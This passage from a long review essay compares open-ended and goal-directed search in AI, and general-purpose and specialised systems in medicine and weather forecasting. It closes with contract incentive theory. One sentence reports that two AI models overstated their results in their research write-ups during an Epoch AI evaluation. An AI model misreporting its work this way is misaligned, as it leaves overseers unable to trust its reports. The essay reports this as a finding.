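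Vacuum tubes are a similar case from technology. Engineers developed them for radio and telephone equipment, and early electronic computers later used thousands of them. A judge in 1910 who scored inventions by how well they could calculate would have given the vacuum tube a score of zero. A companion paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, adds that the more ambitious the goal, the less information its score gives about where to search next.

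The argument is about using closeness to a goal to choose each step. Someone can accept it and still check after every step whether they have reached the goal.

### How novelty search works

Lehman and Stanley's alternative, novelty search, rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. In their main experiment, the candidates were small neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. The algorithm repeats five steps:

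1. Let each network steer the robot for a fixed time.
2. Describe the robot's behaviour in numbers. In the maze, the description was simply the robot's final position.
3. Score each behaviour by its average distance from the most similar behaviours, both in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
4. Add the behaviour to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Breed new networks from the highest scorers, with random changes.

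The score of a behaviour $x$ is

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are its $k$ nearest neighbours. In the maze, the distance is the square of the straight-line distance between two final positions. Suppose $k=3$. A robot that ends in a crowded corner, with neighbours 1, 1 and 2 units away, scores $(1+1+4)/3=2$. A robot that ends in an empty corridor, with neighbours 10, 10 and 20 units away, scores $(100+100+400)/3=200$. The second robot's network is much more likely to have offspring, whether or not it ended nearer the goal. The archive discourages the search from drifting back to places it has already explored.

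Searching for novelty can produce useful behaviour that nobody rewarded directly. A two-legged robot falls over at first, and novelty search rewards each new way of falling. Once the easy ways run out, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with an otherwise identical method that scored each robot by how close it finished to the goal, measured in a straight line. A third version chose parents at random. Both mazes had dead ends close to the goal, where a robot scored well but could go no further. In the hard maze, a successful robot also had to pass through areas with much lower scores.

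| Maze | Novelty search | Closeness to goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, against about 56,000 for the objective-based method. In the hard maze, the objective was no more use than random selection. (Another passage of the paper gives it four successes instead of three, which makes no difference to the result.)

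The unwalled maze shows the main limit of novelty search. Robots that could leave the maze could reach new places just by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and they learned little about getting through the maze. So the method needs a range of behaviours small enough to explore, or one in which new behaviour tends to require new skills.

The designers also helped novelty search considerably by describing each robot by its final position. When they used only its closeness to the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots in quite different places as the same. The amount of detail mattered less. Recording 200 positions along the route (400 numbers per robot) made no significant difference, and even a coarse grid of 16 squares made the search only about three times slower.

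The objective-based method, however, had an unusually bad objective. A score based on distance along the corridors would not have drawn robots into dead ends. But the designer would need to know the route already to calculate that score, and nobody knows the route to solving an ambitious problem.

Novelty search also did better with the two-legged robot. Over 50 runs, its best walkers covered 4.0 metres on average in 15 seconds, compared with 2.9 metres for a method that rewarded distance. The best single result was 13.7 metres for novelty search and 6.8 metres for the distance-based method.

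Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. It doesn't reward refining a solution once it has found one, so they suggest passing promising candidates to an objective-based method. The experiments are old and used networks that are tiny by current standards. They show that having an objective can be worse than having none, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in AI today.

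### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Later researchers applied the idea of stepping stones to AI agents that rewrite their own code. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would change itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic programs. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests and added an archive.

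Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, which at first contains only this agent. A second language model reads the records of the parent's failed tasks and proposes one general improvement. The parent then creates a new agent by making this change to its own code. The system tests the new agent on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it passes. An agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The language models never change, so all the progress comes from better tools and working methods.

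The rule for picking parents favours agents that score well and agents that have few offspring. The weight of an agent is

$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of tasks it solves and $n$ is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of tasks and has four children has a weight of $0.5\times0.2=0.10$. One that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

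Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from Python software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions with parts of the method removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full Darwin Gödel Machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| No archive; always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
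| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |

The gap between 50% and 23% overstates the value of open-ended exploration, because the system without an archive also can't undo a bad change, an ability any sensible engineer would keep. A fairer comparison is with the version that always modifies the best agent so far. The full system beat it by a substantial 10 points on SWE-bench and 8 on Polyglot, though the Polyglot figures come from only 50 tasks. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with an average of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but they seem to have run each of the other versions only once.

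The family tree of the best SWE-bench agent suggests why exploration helped. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, yet their later descendants beat every earlier agent. A system that always built on the current best agent would have abandoned both branches.

Some of the improvements carried over to other models. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. But on Polyglot, with the same model, the original agent solved 35.6% and the evolved one 36.8%.

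The Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore only partly open-ended. It explores widely and keeps agents that look like failures, but its benchmark and its rules for archiving agents and choosing parents are fixed. Zhang and colleagues accept that a truly open-ended process would not tie improvement to a single objective, and suggest letting the tasks evolve too. Their results are good evidence that open-ended exploration can serve a fixed objective, but provide no evidence about systems without one.

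### Successors and Recursive's first results

Some successors change how the system picks or modifies agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, so a mediocre agent can count as valuable if its descendants are excellent. Another successor, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) calls such systems "fully open-ended". This use is looser than Hughes and colleagues' definition, since a system free to rewrite everything may still stop producing new ideas.

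The idea has also reached industry. Four employees of the start-up Recursive co-wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine paper, according to *Recursive Superintelligence*, a page by GV, one of the start-up's investors. Recursive published its first technical results in June 2026. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, runs an experiment, checks the result for cheating and luck, and uses what it learns to choose the next experiment. The system pursues many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones.

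The system set records on three benchmarks. The first was to train a small language model as well as possible in five minutes on one chip. The system cut the model's error from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. Even when it started from a deliberately plain design, it beat the previous record, which dozens of people and hundreds of their agents had reached together. On the second benchmark, it cut the time needed to train a small model to a set standard from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. On the third, it raised the average efficiency score of 235 programs for AI chips from 0.699 to 0.754, where 1 is the estimated optimum.

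Recursive says its system uses principles from open-ended algorithms, but it chose these benchmarks because they have clear measures and give quick feedback. It compared the system with earlier records, not with a version that lacked open-ended search, so this comparison can't show how much that search contributed.

The gains are also small compared with some human inventions. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post, separates deep contributions to the second benchmark from shallower tuning. Its deep examples include Muon, a training method people developed in 2024, which cut the time by 21%. Recursive's system cut it by about 3%. The comparison is a little unfair, because early contributors had much more room for improvement.

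### Famous problems as fixed targets

The most impressive evidence for fixed targets comes from mathematics. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (*"Why would you ruin your career?"*, September 2026). If they all ran throughout, that is about 100 years of combined working time. Their computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

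In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. It makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Computer scientists had looked for such an algorithm for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) relays the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the result.

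*Abandoning Objectives* ends with the advice, "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." Taken literally, this doesn't fit the Navier–Stokes result, where the agents reached one of the most famous goals in mathematics in under four days without anyone abandoning it.

However, the result fits Lehman and Stanley's more careful claim quite well. A theorem gives a reliable test of whether a proof is finished, but no score for how close an unfinished proof is, so it can't lead a search into a dead end as the straight-line distance did in the maze. Thousands of agents can also try very different approaches to the same target. And most of the people who developed language models weren't trying to solve problems in fluid dynamics, so the models are a stepping stone that doesn't resemble the goal.

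The origin of the method is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took it up after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents started from a stepping stone that people had found.

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, September 2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving famous problems is only a proxy for understanding and that AI companies harm mathematics by using these problems as benchmarks. Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, a proof that mathematicians can't learn from would fail the learnability condition for them, however new it was.

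This is an objection to what the target measures, and how much it matters depends on what people want from the answer. A company that needs to connect a network cheaply may be happy with an algorithm that nobody there understands, but a mathematician who hopes to use a proof's ideas elsewhere would need to understand the proof. The spanning-tree paper also suggests that people can recover some of the understanding afterwards by simplifying what the AI found.

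Those who expect fixed targets to win may fairly conclude that AI can make first-rate discoveries without choosing its own aims, if it has a precise target and a reliable way to check its results. But this evidence doesn't show that such a system would have found the right problem to work on, because people had posed both of these problems long before.

### AI research with and without a score

AI research offers a closer comparison, because some of its tasks have a fixed score and others don't. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models in a contest to train a small language model quickly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*,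 note that agents beat the human baseline in this contest too, but that both tasks had an automatic score to improve. Prime Intellect is unsure whether methods from such contests would be useful in real training.

A measurable objective is not always enough to produce a discovery. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. Epoch AI could measure success with a number, so the models' difficulty was at least partly in coming up with a good enough idea.

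Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no such number. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas of language models and the other about detecting when a model's input data have changed. For each question, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

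The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own. But they gave up on good ideas too quickly. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were disappointing. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviews identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats.

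This looks much like the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that always modifies the best agent so far, since an idea that does badly at first isn't tried again. An archive of abandoned ideas might help, but an open research question has no benchmark like the Darwin Gödel Machine's to show when a neglected branch has started to produce better results.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own favoured approaches and knew that AI had written the work. In a repeat of one experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra failed in similar ways, but both models now have stronger successors. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or got stuck on early conclusions. They expect fast progress where success is easy to verify, but doubt that this alone will lead to explosive progress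 in AI. They acknowledge that they were already known for their position in this debate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) notes that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. It also reports that researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some first-stage researchers said they had developed ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas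 they named.

Advocates of open-endedness can reasonably conclude that people still do most of the work of choosing questions and recognising promising failures, so a system that could do it well would be valuable. The evidence does not show that open-ended systems already outperform goal-directed ones at research. Only the maze and walking-robot experiments compared searches with and without an objective, and in both the designers already knew what success would look like.

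## General-purpose and specialised systems when conditions change

The agents in those research tests all ran on general-purpose models, so the results can't show whether breadth is an advantage. Breadth is also different from open-endedness. Someone choosing between a general-purpose system and a specialised one needs to know which performs better on the task today and which loses less performance when conditions change. Medicine provides recent evidence on current performance, and weather forecasting provides the best evidence on the effects of change.

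### Scores on a specialised task

In March 2023 the data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model it had trained on financial and general text. Later that year Li, Chan and colleagues, in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, compared its published scores with those of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not built for finance. GPT-4 did better on most of the tests, but BloombergGPT was better at identifying the names of people and organisations.

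Clinical AI products have since undergone the same kind of test, but there is less agreement about the result. In June 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone and colleagues published a comparison of three general-purpose models with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports the scores on 500 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam (MedQA) and 500 HealthBench items, which measure agreement with expert clinicians.

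| System | Kind | MedQA | HealthBench (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General-purpose | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | General-purpose | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | General-purpose | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | Clinical | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | Clinical | 88.4% | 61.3 |

Twelve clinicians also rated answers to 100 questions that doctors had asked a language model. The clinicians did not know which system had written each answer. They preferred the general-purpose models here too, and rated the clinical products about the same as Google's AI search summaries.

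*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. The researchers had added the 100 real questions because peer reviewers pointed out that general-purpose models may have seen the answers to both public question sets in training. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, alleging that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had been refused. Oermann stood by the results and said that the team had disclosed its relevant interests.

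A second comparison instead favoured the specialised tool, OpenEvidence. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 questions in their own specialties. The answers came from OpenEvidence and three general-purpose models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 24.7 percentage points, while none of the other three won more often than it lost. The statistical analysis was independent of OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions and ran the survey. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom about 1% completed the evaluation.

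Each kind of system therefore did better on questions that doctors had asked that kind of system. According to Feng and colleagues, Oermann's 100 questions came from a hospital version of ChatGPT, and doctors may ask the two tools different things. On 187 HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. The smaller lead would fit a product that does best on the questions its makers tuned it for, but OpenEvidence still led on a set where it had lost badly in Oermann's study. Grading may explain part of that reversal, because Oermann's team had AI models grade the HealthBench answers, while Feng's physicians compared two answers side by side. Different model versions may also have contributed.

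The two studies don't show which kind is better, and neither measured patient outcomes. The two kinds may also differ less than the product names suggest. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes the clinical system Doctorina as specialised components around underlying language models, so a product can offer a narrow service and still depend on a broad model.

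Specialised models do better when one takes size into account. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that MedGemma, a family of small medical models from Google, outperformed much larger general-purpose models on medical images. On *PsychiatryBench*, a set of psychiatric tasks, MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%. It beat nearly all the general-purpose models at classifying specific disorders but scored only 81.7% on writing management plans, compared with 96.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that medical models other than MedGemma-27B were no better than several general-purpose ones. It notes that the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

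A very small model can outperform a much larger one if the task is stable and the owner has the right data. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's own records, sorted patients' requests more accurately than a general-purpose model with 7 billion. The comparison was uneven because the larger model had no training on those records, but many buyers face this choice. But if the hospital reorganises its departments, someone has to label new examples and retrain the small model, while a general-purpose model might only need a new list of departments in its instructions.

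Specialised systems also remain the standard tools for some scientific calculations. AlphaFold predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence, and weather models calculate temperature, wind and pressure across the globe. A language-model agent given either task would normally run one of these programs instead of working out the answer itself, so part of its breadth comes from selecting the right specialised program.

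### Weather that breaks records

Weather models are a good test of how systems handle changing conditions, because every year some places have weather beyond anything in their records. A physics-based model uses equations that hold for any temperature to calculate how the atmosphere will develop. An AI weather model learns patterns from decades of past weather. Comparing the two can test whether a system that learned from the past fails when the present looks different, as critics of machine learning's closed-world assumption expect. Both are narrow systems, so the comparison doesn't show how a general-purpose model would perform.

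*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, and found that HRES predicted record-breaking extremes better. The test cases were heat, cold and wind extremes over land in 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for the same calendar month and cell of a global grid. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

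The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking weather at almost every lead time (how far ahead a forecast looks). The AI models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as though there were a soft limit on what they could predict.

But these AI models each gave a single forecast, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Suppose tomorrow has an equal chance of reaching 38°C or 42°C, and the record is 41°C. A model trained to minimise the squared error will forecast the average, 40°C, and will miss every record on days like this, even if it has learned the odds perfectly. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it will forecast 42°C about half the time, correctly predicting some records and raising some false alarms. Scoring only the record-breaking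 days counts its successes and ignores its false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem and ran a second test on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. But *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which Zhang also co-wrote, compared three AI models with HRES under several scoring methods. HRES tended to do best when only actual records counted, while the AI models generally did better under scores that also penalised false alarms. Neither choice is neutral, and one of the scores that penalise false alarms weights them three times as heavily as misses of the same size.

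*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) compares forecasts by the information they contain and finds GraphCast ahead of HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time. This method measures potential accuracy, which users would get only after correcting the forecasts.

Newer AI models avoid the averaging problem by producing an ensemble of several dozen possible forecasts for the same day. If 10 of 50 forecasts exceed the record, the chance of a new record is about 20%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based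 ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen.

A standard statistical correction cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9–16%, which means much of its problem was a bias that forecasters can remove. The AI ensembles still scored better than the corrected version on measures that also count false alarms.

The result depends partly on which reconstruction of past weather is used to check the forecasts. Wessel and colleagues found 622,799 record-breaking cases in one reconstruction and 795,818 in another, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The AI ensembles had a clear lead when checked against the reconstruction used in the last stage of their training, and little or no lead against the other. They also did better when checked against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin. At those stations, they missed 50–52% of record-breaking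 cases entirely, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four AI ensembles on weather that exceeded past records by increasing margins. For heat, the AI ensembles' advantage over the physics-based ensemble grew with the margin, partly because the physics-based ensemble predicted extreme records too often. For wind, their advantage shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. These results are evidence against a general rule that AI forecasts fail outside past experience, and against assuming that success with heat carries over to wind.

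### Storms missing from the training data

A temperature that London has never had could be normal on a summer afternoon in Seville, so the training data for a global model includes many examples of it. To test how a model handles conditions absent from its training, researchers have to remove examples of those conditions from the training data.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, without any samples in which air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This was roughly equivalent to removing all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms. For comparison, they trained a control version with the same amount of data removed at random but the strong storms kept.

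The control version forecast the storms' strengthening fairly well, but the version trained without strong storms did not. When it started from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it forecast that the storm would weaken. Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day in 2023, but this version forecast a moderate storm instead of a devastating one.

Nothing in the forecast showed that it was wrong. The model was also as accurate as the fully trained one on ordinary weather and weaker storms. A buyer comparing average scores would have seen no difference between the two until a Category 5 storm arrived. This matters for the selection argument because people can't choose the more robust system if their tests don't distinguish it.

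Sun and colleagues also trained versions without the strong storms from just one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions could still forecast some strengthening in that region, apparently because they had learned from strong storms in other oceans. In the western Pacific, the forecasts for three of the 13 storms were about as good as the fully trained model's. The training data for all versions also included deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics, but these didn't help, probably because they draw their energy from a different process.

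Newer models may do better, but nobody has given them the same test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) studied 178 cyclones but did not withhold strong storms from training. In its main comparison for 2025, an AI ensemble called FGN predicted the storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms. But a city deciding whether to evacuate also needs to know the peak winds, which FGN underestimated and the physics-based ensemble predicted more accurately.

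These studies suggest that broad training helps when a new situation works in the same way as something in the training data. This favours general-purpose models to some extent, since their training data covers more. But breadth alone isn't enough, because training on one kind of storm did little to help FourCastNet forecast another. Equations that hold everywhere can also make a very narrow system robust.

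Lehman and colleagues gave driving as an example of the same problem, but didn't test it. They thought it extremely ambitious to expect a self-driving system trained only in the United States to drive in Britain without further training, although people do this on holiday. If driving resembles the cyclone experiment, such a system would cope better with rain than with roundabouts, because rain makes roads slippery in the same way in both countries, while British traffic goes around roundabouts in the opposite direction.

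### Varied work

Language models have no exact equivalent of the missing storms, because their training data cover so much that it is hard to find a task unlike anything in them. A more practical test is to give them many different jobs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the agent's result is at least as good as the professional's.

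The best agent at launch scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The top score had risen more than 16-fold in 13 months.

This rise is a good argument for general-purpose systems, since one new model improved results across many kinds of work. A company with a separate system for each kind would have had to improve every one. But Claude Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, and the index doesn't include a specialised system for each type of project for comparison. The index also measures how many different jobs an agent can do, not how well it keeps doing one job as that job changes.

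### Learning after release

Most deployed models, whether general-purpose or specialised, do not update their weights from use. If a user corrects a model's mistake, the correction lasts only as long as it stays in the conversation or in stored notes, unless the developer includes it in later training. A model with fixed weights is easier to test before release, but its knowledge becomes outdated over time.

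The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on new data, but a network trained this way often forgets what it learned earlier and may also gradually lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this loss in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of image apart. Its accuracy fell from about 89% on early tasks to about 77% by the 2,000th, roughly what a far simpler network achieves, although the later tasks were no harder. The researchers prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least-used units to random values.

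Forgetting in language models also looks easier to reduce than it did. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts, then measured how much its score fell on questions it could previously answer. Ordinary training cut the score by 89%. A method that updated only the few memory entries most relevant to the new facts cut it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well. This result is still a long way from a model that can learn safely for years from millions of users, some of whom will try to teach it falsehoods. The common workaround in 2026 is to leave the model's weights unchanged and give it notes, search tools and long documents.

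Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton argue that no amount of training before release can remove the need to learn afterwards. Their "big world hypothesis" is that for many problems the world is vastly larger than any agent, so the agent can never store the right response to everything. For example, a delivery driver who can remember only one town's potholes will have a smoother ride by learning each town's potholes on arrival, and forgetting the last town's, than by memorising the worst potholes in the country and never updating the list. This is true even if no pothole ever changes, because the potholes that matter depend on where the driver is. Javed and Sutton argue that larger computers don't remove the problem, because the world contains those computers too and becomes more complicated along with them.

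If the hypothesis is right, a modest system that keeps learning could outperform a much broader one that has stopped learning. But the hypothesis doesn't cover how much of a particular job requires knowledge that a large model doesn't already store. For many office tasks, that missing knowledge may be small enough to fit in the model's notes.

### The cost of keeping up

Until models can learn reliably in use, someone has to pay to keep them up to date, and that cost affects the main economic argument for specialised systems. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) points out that most agents send every request to one large general-purpose model, although many are comparatively simple, and argues that small models should take over most of this work. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) likewise recommends small models by default for steps such as calling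 a tool or filling in a form, and a large one only for the hardest cases.

The savings can be large. In the MedGemma evaluation, the smallest model's computing cost was one five-hundredth of the most expensive comparator's. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a month, and each call costs 5 cents with a large model and, at the same ratio, 0.01 cents with a small one. (Actual prices vary widely between models.) Using the large model for everything costs $50,000 a month. If small models handle 80% of the calls, the monthly bill falls to $10,000 for the large model and $80 for the small ones, which saves about $479,000 a year.

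Now suppose the company needs five small models for different jobs, and it costs $10,000 to collect new examples for one of them, retrain it and test it. If the work changes once a year, upkeep costs $50,000 and the small models are a bargain. If it changes every month, upkeep costs $600,000 and the company would have done better with the large model alone. In general, the small models are worth having if

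$$n\,u\,c<S,$$

where $n$ is the number of models, $u$ the number of updates each needs per year, $c$ the cost of an update and $S$ the yearly saving on calls. In this example the limit is between nine and ten updates a year.

The limit also depends on prices. If the large model becomes 90% cheaper and the small ones don't, the yearly saving drops to about $47,000, which doesn't cover one round of updates. Cheaper retraining raises the limit, and AI agents that can collect examples and run tests themselves may make retraining much cheaper. The large model also needs some upkeep, since a new version may respond differently to old instructions, but the company has only one model to check.

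Specialised systems aren't always cheaper. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* cites an evaluation in which specialised clinical agents were modestly more accurate than language models used on their own, but used more than ten times as many tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. At the same price per token, a question that costs 5 cents with a language model alone would cost over 50 cents with an agent.

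Keeping a large model as a fallback is a sensible compromise, because it can handle unfamiliar requests while the company retrains a small one. This works only if the unfamiliar requests can be detected. Detection can be hard, as the cyclone forecasts show: a model trained without examples of strong storms still produced a forecast for one, just as it did for any other weather.

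## How the design of contracts and grants shapes what gets invented

Nobody could tell from FourCastNet's ordinary test scores which version would fail in a strong storm, so a contract that paid for average accuracy would have paid the same for both. Buyers of almost anything new face this problem, because they can pay only for what they can describe and check. Economists have studied how this affects teachers, builders and scientists, and much of what they found applies to AI developers.

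### Paying for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which standard tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics can be right even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly. Teachers have limited time, so when their pay depends on test scores, each hour they spend on untested skills loses them pay they could have earned by teaching tested ones.

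Suppose a homeowner hires a builder and can measure the builder's speed but not the builder's care. For a fixed wage, the builder will work 40 hours a week and divide them as the homeowner asks. If $t_1$ hours go on care and $t_2$ on speed, the value of the week's work in pounds is

$$B=100\sqrt{t_1t_2}.$$

An even split makes the work worth £2,000. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder works 50 hours instead of 40 but spends them all on speed, so $t_1=0$ and the work is worth nothing.

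In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a fixed wage beats any bonus proportional to measured performance if an essential part of the work, such as care, is unmeasured. They use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Such bonuses are common in commercial construction, where the work is more standardised and buyers can specify and check its quality.

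The case for a fixed wage is weaker if the unmeasured task is useful but not essential. If $t_1$ hours on care and $t_2$ hours on speed are worth $50t_2+200\sqrt{t_1}$ in pounds, the best split of 40 hours is four on care and 36 on speed, worth £2,200. Fifty hours on speed alone are worth £2,500, so a bonus that costs less than £300 a week would pay for itself.

### When the plans turn out to be wrong

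Under a fixed-price contract, the seller keeps whatever it saves, so it has a good reason to cut costs. But it owes the buyer only what the plans describe, so the two sides must renegotiate if the plans need changing. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the seller's costs and adds a fee, which makes changes easier to agree but gives the seller little reason to economise. Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, showed that buyers should prefer cost-plus contracts for more complex projects, for which complete plans are expensive to write.

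Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give a simple version of the model. Let $\tau$ be the probability that the plans cover whatever happens. Let $c_F$ and $c_P$ be the costs under a fixed price and cost-plus, and let $v_F$ and $v_P$ be the project's value under each contract if the plans need changing. Cost-plus is better if

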